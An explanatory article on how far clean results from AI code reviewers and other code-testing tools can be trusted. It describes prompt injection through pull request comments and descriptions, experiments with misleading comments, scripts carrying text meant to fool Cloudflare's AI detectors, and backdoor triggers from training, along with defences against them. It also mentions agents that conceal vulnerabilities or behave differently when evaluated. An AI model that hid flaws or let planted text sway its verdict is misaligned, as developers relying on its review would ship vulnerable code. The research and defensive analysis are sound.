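# Manipulated AI Vulnerability Scanners and Code-Testing Tools, and the False Assurance They Could Create

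## What code-testing tools do and what a clean result means

Code-testing tools check software for flaws before its developers release it. Some read the code, some run it, and newer ones send it to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and pass on the model's comments. Developers use the results to decide whether a change is ready to release. When a tool reports a flaw, someone can check the line in question to see whether the report is right. When it reports nothing, there is no particular line to check, and the developer has to decide how much to trust the clean result. False assurance is confidence in software based on a test result that does not justify it. It can come from a weak tool, or from a good tool that someone has manipulated to miss a particular flaw.

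### One pull request through the pipeline

On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and other people and programs check it before it joins the project. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) describes how each commit or merge sets off routine jobs that tidy the formatting, look for leftover to-do notes, and test whether the new code breaks the old. Security tools run alongside these jobs.

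A pull request for a photo site might add a page where users upload pictures, with code that reads the caption from each file and saves it in a database. The code that unpacks the file could crash on a damaged picture, the database could run a caption as a command instead of storing it as text, and the new page could let one user replace another user's photos.

A static analyser looks for flaws by examining code without running it. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, runs a library of queries, each describing one kind of flaw. For the caption, the relevant query follows the data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, and raises an alert if nothing on the way makes it safe. An analyser's main strength is that it can follow branches of the program that no test ever runs, but it finds only what its queries describe. The developers know the rule about who may replace whose photos,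 but no stock query contains it. GitHub ships a default query set that limits low-confidence results and an extended set that adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity, so a pull request that comes back clean from the default set can still raise alerts with the extended one.

A fuzzer does run the code, on many generated inputs, and records crashes and other faults. It needs a harness, a small program that feeds those inputs to the code under test; here the harness would pass thousands of damaged pictures to the unpacking function. When Google (2021) released its fuzzing tool ClusterFuzzLite, it pointed out that NIST, the US standards institute, lists fuzzing among the minimum requirements for verifying code. Google's *Running ClusterFuzzLite* gives ten minutes as the default for a pull request, with a separate mode for batch runs, and InfoQ (2021) adds that the short run stops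 at the first crash. A clean result from a default pull-request run therefore means that no generated input caused a recordable fault within ten minutes in the part of the program that the harness reaches. Replacing another user's photo causes no crash, so the fuzzer will not report it unless somebody first writes a check that treats it as a fault.

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads code or a proposed change and reports flaws. GitHub's Copilot code review is designed to read the changed lines of a pull request and the surrounding metadata, and it can also search the rest of the project for context. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) observes that such a reviewer follows no predefined rules; its behaviour comes from the code and documentation used to train the model. It has a real chance of noticing that the new page never checks who owns a photo,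 because it has processed many programs that do check. A clean result from an AI reviewer is also the hardest to interpret, because there is no list of what the model checked, whereas anyone can look up which queries an analyser ran.

The AI reviewer also has more ordinary gaps. According to GitHub's user guide, Copilot code review skips dependency files, log files and SVG images. By default, it reviews a pull request only once, so it doesn't review commits pushed later. If the service that gathers wider context fails, Copilot still produces a review, but a more limited one. The guide warns that Copilot may miss problems and advises users to add a human review.

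An automatic fixer proposes or applies a code change to remove a flaw that another tool has reported. GitHub's Copilot Autofix starts from a CodeQL alert. According to GitHub's application card, which describes how the product works and its limits, a language model receives the alert, short snippets of code around the places it names, roughly the first ten lines of each file involved, and the help text for the query. The model then proposes a change and explains it. A more autonomous version, according to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, explores the code more widely and can re-run CodeQL on its own fix before it opens a pull request. Both versions need an alert to start from, so neither addresses a flaw that the analyser missed. According to the card, a fix may also leave the flaw in place, remove part of it or add a new one, and the system does not understand the programmer's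 intent. A developer can infer little from the absence of a suggestion, because it can mean that the alert type is unsupported, that the file is too large or that the model is short of capacity.

The last tool is the gate, a check that a change must pass before anyone can merge or release it. A gate checks the other tools' results, not the code itself. According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, its gate blocks a merge when a required tool has raised an alert of a chosen severity, has not finished, or is missing from the project. The rule does not apply to groups of pull requests in a merge queue, or to some of the updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's bot for outdated dependencies. An alert also blocks a merge only if every line it identifies is within the change. If the caption passes through an old function on its way to the database, CodeQL may raise a valid alert that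 does not block the merge.

Until recently, AI code reviews were only advisory. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that a Copilot approval can count toward the approvals a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Where they turn it on, a review that finds no problems can count toward the approvals needed to merge the code.

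### Recall, false alarms and blind spots

Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that is not there. A tool can score perfectly on one measure and still be useless, for example by flagging every line (perfect recall) or by reporting only one obvious flaw (perfect precision).

Measuring recall needs a list of the real flaws, and nobody has a complete one. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes a recent attempt to approximate one. ReviewBench runs every AI reviewer on the same 219 pull requests, from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. GitHub collected candidate flaws from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates and assessed the rest. Recall on ReviewBench is the share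 of this list that a reviewer finds. A flaw that all of those sources missed isn't on the list, so failing to report it doesn't lower a reviewer's recall. In a second set of scores, an AI judge also credits valid findings from outside the list, but these scores still leave out flaws that no reviewer found.

Developers of these tools trade recall against false alarms on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built the reviewer in its coding product Codex, and they accept "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that developers trust. They reason that a noisy tool ends up switched off, and they give a formula for the value of a comment. Write q for the chance that it is correct, S for the cost it saves if correct, V for the cost of checking it and F for the damage if it is a false alarm. The comment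 is worth

$$qS - V - (1-q)F$$

which is positive only when q is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose a correct comment saves ten hours, checking it takes one, and a false alarm does two hours' worth of damage. Then the reviewer should hold back any suspicion that is less than 25% likely to be right. If the flaw would cost a hundred hours, the bar falls to about 3%, so a good deal hangs on how well the model guesses severity. Under such a policy, an empty review means that no suspicion cleared the bar. There may have been several below it.

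Average recall also doesn't show whether a tool has a blind spot, meaning a kind of flaw, or a condition, for which its recall is far below its average. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flaw. One tool might catch 90% of each kind, while another catches all of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Both have 90% recall, but a clean result from the second gives no assurance to a team worried about the tenth kind.

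### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a given flaw. A tool with 90% recall and no false alarms stops 45 of the 50 and passes the other 955 changes, 5 of which are flawed. A change picked at random had a 5% chance of containing the flaw before the test, and one that passes has about a 0.5% chance. The clean result cuts the risk about tenfold but does not eliminate it.

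In general, let p be the share of changes that contain the flaw, r the tool's recall for it, and a the share of sound changes that the tool stops by mistake. If the team holds back everything that the tool flags, then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

False alarms barely change the figure. If the tool wrongly stops a tenth of the sound changes, it rises from 0.52% to 0.58%. The starting share of flawed changes matters much more, so a clean result from the same tool gives less assurance when more of the changes are flawed to begin with. With 10 flawed changes in the 1,000, the figure is 0.1%, and with 200 it is 2.4%.

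A team sees only the 45 reports and 955 passes, not p or r. A perfect tool would produce those counts if 45 changes were flawed, and a tool with 50% recall would produce them if 90 were. In the second case, 4.7% of the passed changes are flawed, compared with none in the first. The team can't tell the two cases apart from the counts alone, so a hidden drop in recall could look like an improvement in the code. For this reason, testers use seeded flaws, which are known flaws placed in test code to see whether a tool reports them.

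The arithmetic above assumes that an AI reviewer has 90% recall and raises no false alarms. Both assumptions are generous, especially the second. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested reviewers on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. Its own system scored 25.10% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the same model running under Anthropic's Claude Code scored 11.57%. By the usual formula for F1, a reviewer with 90% recall would score as low as 25% only if about six in seven of its comments matched none of the verified ones. The test covers review comments of every sort, so it doesn't measure recall for security flaws in particular.

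### How a tool comes to miss a flaw

An ordinary miss is a flaw that the tool failed to catch, though it usually catches flaws of that kind. Some of these misses are due only to chance, because a language model's output varies from run to run and a fuzzer's inputs are partly random. Running the tool again may well find the flaw.

Accidental bias is a blind spot that nobody planned. According to GitHub (2026), before 27 August 2026 Copilot code review did not cover very large pull requests, or those written by bots when the review was requested automatically. The causes appear mundane (the bots had no licensed account to attribute the review to), but they excluded whole classes of change. Trębacz and colleagues found a subtler case in which their reviewer, tested on known issues from OpenAI's own code, caught a consistently higher share of the issues in human-written code than of those in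 code generated by Codex.

A deliberately biased tool produces the same empty report, but someone has chosen its blind spot and knows where it is. The formula assumes that flaws are placed without regard to the blind spot, so that the tool's overall recall is a fair guide to how many it will catch. Someone who knows the blind spot can put a flaw inside it, and the relevant figure is then the tool's recall there, which may be close to zero. OpenAI's choice of fewer comments is also deliberate, but OpenAI announced it and did not aim it at any one flaw.

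Bias can enter a tool through the material it reads, its settings, its released software or its model's training. Different people control each of these.

A pull request's author controls much of what an AI reviewer reads, including the code, the comments in it and the description. GitHub's Copilot code review also takes a project's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. The author can therefore write some of the reviewer's instructions too.

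The project's administrators control most of the settings, including the query set, the fuzzing time, the severity at which the gate blocks a merge, and whether Copilot gives a pull request a "Lite" review or the longer "Balanced" one. Each setting can be lenient for an innocent reason, usually to reduce cost or noise, and a lenient setting looks the same whether it was chosen in good or bad faith.

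The released software is the analyser, fuzzer or review service as the supplier ships it. The supplier can alter it, and so can anyone who breaks into the supplier's build or distribution systems. Provenance, verifiable evidence of where a tool or model came from and how it was built, is meant to expose changes made by intruders. Users of a hosted reviewer have little to inspect. For example, GitHub chooses the models and prompts behind Copilot code review and doesn't let customers switch the model.

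Training affects only tools that contain a model, so it doesn't affect conventional fuzzers. It can bias a model unintentionally. For example, GitHub warns in its application card for Autofix that the tool may do worse on code and comments in languages other than English, because its training data is mostly English. Someone with access to the training could also try to teach the model a hidden behaviour that switches on when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger.

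### How much code now passes through AI tools

Most usage counts come from the companies that sell the tools. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) reports that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub presents as a virtue: "Silence is better than noise." Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, along with every pull request inside the company. The use of AI-assisted review rose by more than 90% in the year to September 2026, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's annual statistics.

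The best available evidence on the use of automatic fixing is that GitHub enables Copilot Autofix by default for every project that uses CodeQL, though an administrator can turn it off. This indicates how many projects could receive a suggested fix, but not how many developers accept one.

More of the code under review also comes from AI agents, which started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, an independent study by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), describes it as now common for one AI agent to write a change and another to review it. The study notes that a human may also have reviewed the change in ways its data doesn't show. When no human has, an empty AI review is all anyone has to rely on. Trębacz and colleagues, who built one of these reviewers, call over-reliance on it "a serious risk".

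## Three views on how far AI code review can be trusted

Security specialists disagree about how much an AI reviewer's approval should count. Some hold that it should never be enough, because whoever writes a change can influence the model that reviews it. Others point to the flaws that AI reviewers find and the amount of code that nobody has time to read. A third view is that a tool deserves trust only as far as tests show what it catches and other checks back it up. The same people can hold more than one of these views, and officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, have argued for parts of all three.

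### An approval should never be enough

The argument starts from prompt injection, in which a language model treats text that someone has placed in its input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post, David C, a technical director there, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which, for example, a photo site's database runs a caption as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the caption to the database separately, so that the database never runs the caption, whatever it contains.

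A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The instruction to look for flaws, the code, and a comment claiming that the code is safe are all part of that sequence. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train the model to prioritize its instructions. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever stop them completely.

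He therefore advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary, rule-based controls. He cites a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a project that doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests shouldn't let a model approve them either, once it has read what the author wrote. The model could still post comments, since a comment doesn't merge code.

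Defra, the UK's environment department, has turned this advice into a rule for its own developers. Its *Security* guidance requires a human approval step between a model's output and anything that merges code, and a second reviewer for security-critical parts of a program. Under this rule, a team could turn on GitHub's new Copilot approvals only if it also required a person's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations not to deploy an AI agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain. An AI reviewer that only posts comments is easy to contain but much harder to understand, because it leaves no list of what it checked.

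The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, goes further and advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent's output informs security decisions, or if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems. This covers an AI reviewer that examines outside contributions, even one that can only comment, because its comments inform security decisions. The institute also doubts that human oversight would make such agents safe, because people working under time pressure tend to accept what the AI proposes. This is a problem for Defra's rule, which works only if the person approving a change has actually read it.

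This argument is based on how language models work. It establishes that a misleading statement could change a verdict, but finding out how often one would takes experiments. It is also a much stronger reason to doubt a reviewer's approvals than its warnings, because a developer can check a warning. Much of the AI Now Institute's concern is about agents that can run code on the user's machine, and that concern doesn't apply to a reviewer that can't.

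### People cannot read all the code

Andrew Wesie, the technology chief of the security firm Theori, argues in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that human review was a bottleneck even before AI began writing code. He says there is now "no option except to use automated review tools" for line-by-line checking. He would keep people for work that needs judgement, such as deciding who might attack a system and how its parts should fit together. He says automation supplements human experts in a security review and doesn't replace them.

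Theori's evidence is *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a July 2026 report from Xint, the automated testing product that Theori sells. A single researcher used Xint to scan 28 applications in one week. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 of them from scratch, and the other was a large message-board system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Each scan took about 30 minutes, plus 10 for validation. The scans produced 8,827 detections, which Xint merged into 513 distinct findings, and further checks left 434. Nearly all of the drop came from merging repeated reports of the same flaw, while the checks removed only 79 findings, or 15% of the distinct ones.

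Xint's findings also bear on what AI handles well. Textbook flaws such as SQL injection were rare, because the models that wrote the code had mostly avoided them. Missing limits on resource use were the most common flaw, at 21% of findings. Access-control flaws made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in the large one. Wesie's explanation is that models do best with flaws visible in a line or two and struggle when the answer depends on the whole system. For example, the number of requests a service should expect may appear nowhere in the code.

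Theori has an interest in these results, and its account of the checking is inconsistent. It states on one page of the report that proof-of-concept attacks proved the 434 findings exploitable, but in the caveats it calls them "not exploit-proven" and explains that nobody ran live attacks. The safer reading is that Theori rechecked each finding against the source code. The estimates of the labour saved also vary. The report estimates that a human tester would need at least a day per application, while *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026), the company's announcement of the same work, says an experienced team would need weeks for one. More importantly for anyone relying on a clean result, the report includes only flaws that Xint found. Theori had no separate list of the flaws in these applications, so it could not work out how many Xint missed.

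Anthropic has published much larger totals. In February 2026, it announced that its model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026). One was in CGIF, a library for making GIF images, and finding it required an understanding of how GIF compression works. Anthropic pointed out that tests could run every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw.

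A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 issues. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic and six outside security firms assessed 1,752 of the issues the model had rated high or critical and judged over 90% of them valid. Companies with early access also scanned their own code. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, according to Anthropic, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

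By October the company's total had passed 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. More recent work has turned to logic bugs, in which software breaks its own unwritten rules without crashing, such as by letting one user replace another's photos. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

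Some support comes from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which uses the tools but doesn't sell them. It ran weekly sessions in which nine public bodies scanned their own published code with AI models. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each before staff time, although the teams already knew about some of them. The models followed flaws from one service into another, which conventional scanners can't do. The centre is keen to find uses for AI, but it acknowledges the labour involved. One team passed each project through six AI stages, most of which challenged the one before, and a person still checked every line of the output.

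Human reviewers miss things too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that when the security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, the tests turned up four new flaws, one of them in code its analysts had already examined by hand. All 50 models completed the basic research tasks, which 55% of models had failed a year earlier. Anyone who wants a human to make the final decision has to consider what the human may miss as well as what the model may miss.

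### Trust should depend on what a tool catches

Nearly all of these figures are based on flaws that a tool found. The value of a clean result depends on recall, the share of existing flaws that the tool finds, which can be low even when most of its findings are valid. CyberGym comes closer to measuring recall because it tests models on known flaws. But a model that averages 85% could still consistently miss one type of flaw, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real systems.

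A comparison by the security company Echo suggests how large the gaps can be. Echo had three models search the same versions of three open-source projects under the same procedure. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, they produced 446 findings, which came down to 121 distinct potential issues once Echo had removed duplicates and false alarms. All three models found just one of the 121. Two models found another 20, and the remaining 100 came from one model alone. The average model therefore found about 48 of the 121:

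$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 20 \times 2 + 1 \times 3}{3} \approx 48$$

If all 121 are real, average recall was at most 39%, since this list, like ReviewBench's, is incomplete. The true overlap between models may be larger than it looks, because a false alarm that survived the checks would probably come from only one model, and a second run of the same model might well have found some of what the first missed. Even so, a clean result from any one of these models would have been weak evidence that the code was safe. Running all three was much better than running one, which is the practical reason for using independent checks.

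Those figures concern ordinary misses, but security agencies also warn about bias. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, notes that corrupted training data can bias an agent's decisions. It also describes agents that conceal vulnerabilities they have found, and agents that behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation. The agencies want organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Deciding alone whether a security-critical change may go ahead does not seem to be such a task.

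Other officials would use AI widely but add other kinds of checks. In March 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, called for AI to review all code, whoever or whatever wrote it. His other demands, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, include provable provenance for models and fixed rules that limit what a program can do even if an attacker has compromised it. His colleague Ruth C recommends that both AI and people verify what a model finds, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. An AI review alone would not meet NIST's minimum requirements for verifying code, because they include fuzzing.

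Outsiders have had trouble checking even the published successes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier finds "something fishy" in the data and complains that Anthropic withholds the details behind its figures, in effect asking for trust. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated from Anthropic's public ledger that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic attributes this to the pace of human review. By October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates, so nearly four in five had been assessed only by a model.

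Testing a tool on known flaws may not reveal deliberate bias, because the tester has to choose which flaws to use, and whoever biased the tool will have picked a kind that the tester is unlikely to try. Measured recall may also be higher than recall in daily use if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Where the views part

How far an AI reviewer can be trusted depends largely on whether text inside a pull request can sway its verdict in practice. If this seldom works, David C's objection remains correct in principle, but a project loses little by ignoring it. If it works often and takes little effort, an approval isn't safe to rely on, however many real flaws the tool has found. Someone might also bias the tool beforehand, through its settings, its released software or its training, and keeping untrusted text away from the model would not help. Chismon demands provenance to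 guard against this danger.

Automatic fixes divide people in a similar way. Wesie wants patches that remove the root cause and break nothing else. A team that lets a tool both report and repair flaws in its code needs a way to check whether a patch meets that standard, and the alert disappearing may not be enough evidence.

The three views also differ on whether the harm exceeds the benefit. An AI reviewer that never reports one kind of flaw can still catch many others, and a team that changed nothing else would be better off with it. The AI Now Institute would give up that benefit in sensitive settings to avoid the risk, while Wesie thinks nobody can do without it. Surveys of how much developers trust the tool matter because the answer depends partly on whether they relax their other checks once they have it.

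The case for measured recall depends most on whether an audit can find a bias that someone has tried to hide. If seeded flaws can expose that bias, buyers can trust a tool as far as its results justify. Otherwise, a good score could itself create false assurance, and the safest course would be David C's approach of never treating the tool's verdict as final.

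## Can misleading text change an AI reviewer's verdict?

An AI reviewer would be harder to mislead if it read only the code, but code doesn't always show what it is meant to do. If the description of the photo site's pull request included the rule that only a photo's owner may replace it, a reviewer could notice that the new page never checks who the owner is. A comment that another function has already limited the caption's length could prevent a false alarm. *LAURA* (2025) describes a review system that gives its model the title and description of each pull request to help it infer the purpose of the change.

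Good descriptions of code changes can greatly improve an AI tool's results. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) compared tools that trace a flaw back to the change that introduced it. The tools based on language models did well on the Linux kernel and poorly on three other collections of code. The main reason is probably that Linux developers write unusually detailed notes when they fix a flaw, naming the change at fault and explaining what went wrong. These notes contain much of the answer, so the models would probably do badly if the notes were wrong.

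### Why a reviewer cannot check every claim

Many claims are about code the reviewer may not see. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 functions with known vulnerabilities and found that none could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 72% of 138 functions, though a language model made those judgements. In about a fifth of the cases that needed outside evidence, the answer depended on what the calling function had checked beforehand. A comment can assert that the caller has checked the data, and a reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't tell whether that is true.

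*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that adding code from related functions did not consistently improve detection. According to *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), well-chosen context helps, but adding context indiscriminately costs more and can make a model miss problems it would otherwise catch.

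A reviewer cannot verify some claims from code, however much it is given. For example, a comment might say that a separate server filters all uploads, or that a colleague approved the design last month. The broad claim that a program is free of flaws is also hard to verify. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can settle this question for every possible program. A narrow claim, such as that line 12 limits the length of the caption, is much easier to check because the reviewer can read that line.

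### Thornton's test of misleading comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments could make a model miss a flaw it would otherwise catch. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known flaw, and varied only the comments. Every program had five variants: no comments, accurate comments, neutral comments, comments that misdescribed the code, and comments written to dissuade a reviewer from reporting the flaw. The first 30 programs had three further variants, each with a more elaborate kind of misleading comment.

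The table compares the uncommented programs with those whose comments tried to dissuade the reviewer. All eight models received an ordinary request for a security review. The last two columns count flaws that a model caught in one version of a program but missed in the other.

| Model | Caught, no comments | Caught, misleading comments | Caught only without comments | Caught only with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
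| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Sonar Pro had the largest drop, with five flaws lost and two gained. If the comments made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With the misleading comments, the five commercial models (the top five in the table) lost 14 flaws and gained 13 in total. Thornton ran each combination only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for many of these changes.

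The test could still have missed a small effect. If the comments had made a model miss five more flaws out of 100 and catch no new ones, the result would have fallen just short of significance (p = 0.063), yet Thornton considers a five-point effect important in practice. The elaborate comments were no better than the simple ones at misleading the models. Detection seemed to rise with them, but mostly because the 30 programs they appeared in were easier and included no Java.

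The choice of model affected detection far more than the comments did. The three open-source models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws in uncommented code. Most of the commercial models also missed a few particular flaws in that code, such as one that leaked a secret through the program's running time.

Thornton then tested four defences on four of the commercial models. Removing every comment before the review gave an overall detection rate of 93.2%. Reviewing each program twice, with and without comments, and keeping whatever either pass found gave 96.1%. Giving the model a static analyser's findings to verify did best, at 96.9%, and caught 27 of 57 flaws that the models had missed without a defence. Adding a warning about suspicious comments gave 95.1% but caught none of the 57. These rates apparently include results for the elaborate comments on the easier programs, so they aren't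 strictly comparable with the table.

Thornton advises against removing comments, arguing that this takes away context weaker models need. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek Chat fell from 93% to 89%, the same as its rate on uncommented code, and its earlier gain from misleading comments could have been chance. Sonar Pro fell from 92% to 91%, but it had the highest score on uncommented code, so it is hardly a weak model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better with the comments removed. Thornton didn't test the defences on the open-source models.

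### What the test leaves open

Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and static analysers could detect every flaw in them. The code a model reviewed therefore contained the evidence against a misleading comment. The test doesn't cover false claims about functions in other files or misleading pull request descriptions. Thornton also didn't count false alarms, so the scores reflect only recall.

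The scoring may also have favoured the commented versions. A program counted a flaw as caught if the review contained a suitable keyword, and a review could include that keyword just by repeating a comment. An audit of 14 reviews of the elaborate versions found one such case, but 14 reviews are too few to give a reliable rate.

Thornton also set the comments in advance. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that a persistent author could still sway reviewers that had resisted fixed claims.

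In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models on functions from real projects, along with notes presented as a static analyser's output. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. DeepSeek's chat model caught 64% of flaws when given the false reassurances, down from 75% with true notes about the same operations. Of the seven models tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, apparently because they led the models to look for the check and find it.

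The false reassurances were not much harder to disprove than the false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the reassurances and 79% of the alarms. In an ordinary review, though, it often repeated a reassurance as fact. The size of the effect varies. On a fresh set of functions, the same model lost only six points, which could be chance. A model may also give more weight to notes from an analyser than to comments from the developer who wrote a change.

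These results suggest that misleading text has little effect when a flaw is plain from the code, and more when it gives the model a reason to stop looking. Someone who wants to hide a flaw is unlikely to choose an obvious one, so Thornton's results are weak support for merging code on an AI's approval, though they are some evidence that a stray inaccurate comment won't ruin a review.

### Attempts to mislead Cloudflare's detection

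People already try to mislead AI systems in this way. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. According to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), its researchers were investigating a rise in scripts that ran VPN and proxy services in March 2026 when they found scripts containing text addressed to AI systems and meant to pass the code off as harmless. Because Cloudflare caught these scripts, they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

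The researchers then added misleading text to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and gave them to seven models, which the report does not name. The models detected an average of 67% of the scripts without the added text. This fell to 53% in the worst conditions with the text, but rose in others where the text aroused suspicion. File size may account for some of the fall, because the comparison doesn't fully separate its effect from that of the text.

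File size had a much larger effect. The models caught nearly all of the small scripts but fewer than one in five of the very large ones, whether or not these contained misleading text. The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, so some of the misses may have involved code the model never received. But they report that models also failed on scripts that fitted in full.

These detection rates don't apply to reviewing code for accidental flaws. Cloudflare's models had to decide whether a whole script was abusive, which often depends on its purpose. The same proxy can serve an honest customer or a criminal, so a statement about its purpose can more easily influence the verdict. An accidental flaw is usually a small mistake in code with a legitimate purpose, and the reviewer has to notice that a check is missing. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the test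 didn't measure how often the models would block harmless ones.

### Separating the code from claims about it

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to treat pull request titles, descriptions and comments as untrusted input. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* also warns against approving an AI agent's change based on its description. A team can follow this advice and still use the text if part of the review assesses the code separately from the claims made about it.

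One defence is to have the model review the code twice, first without the code author's description or comments and then with them. If the second pass can add warnings but not cancel them, misleading text can't remove anything the first pass found. This also avoids choosing between Cloudflare, which recommends removing comments, and Thornton, who advises against it. The rule against cancelling warnings is important because Liu and Gao had a model judge the code first and then reconsider with the analyser's notes, and this did little to protect it from false reassurances.

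The costs are a second review and more false alarms. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, and the mistakes are independent, the two together flag

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^2 = 19\%$$

In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the figure would be lower. Even so, the first pass would raise some alarms that the author's explanation could have resolved. If the model has learned in training to miss a flaw, both passes may miss it.

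A team can reduce false warnings by letting an author's claim cancel a warning when it comes with evidence the reviewer can check. If the author says that another function limits the caption's length, the reviewer needs to see that function and confirm that every route to the database goes through it. If a separate server does the filtering, its settings or a test of its behaviour might be enough. Without such evidence, the warning stays. Much of the extra work falls on honest authors, who have to document things a colleague might have taken on trust.

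Instructing the model to distrust what it reads would be simpler, but the results are mixed. In Thornton's test, such an instruction cut the number of flaws the model missed because of misleading comments from 14 to 4. The best instruction in Liu and Gao's study raised the detection rate under false reassurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose it. On new functions, the rate rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

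A separate checking step worked better. The model first compares each claim with the code, then reviews the code in a second call using a list of the claims that the code contradicts. This doubles the number of calls. On new functions, it raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66%. Qwen-Plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

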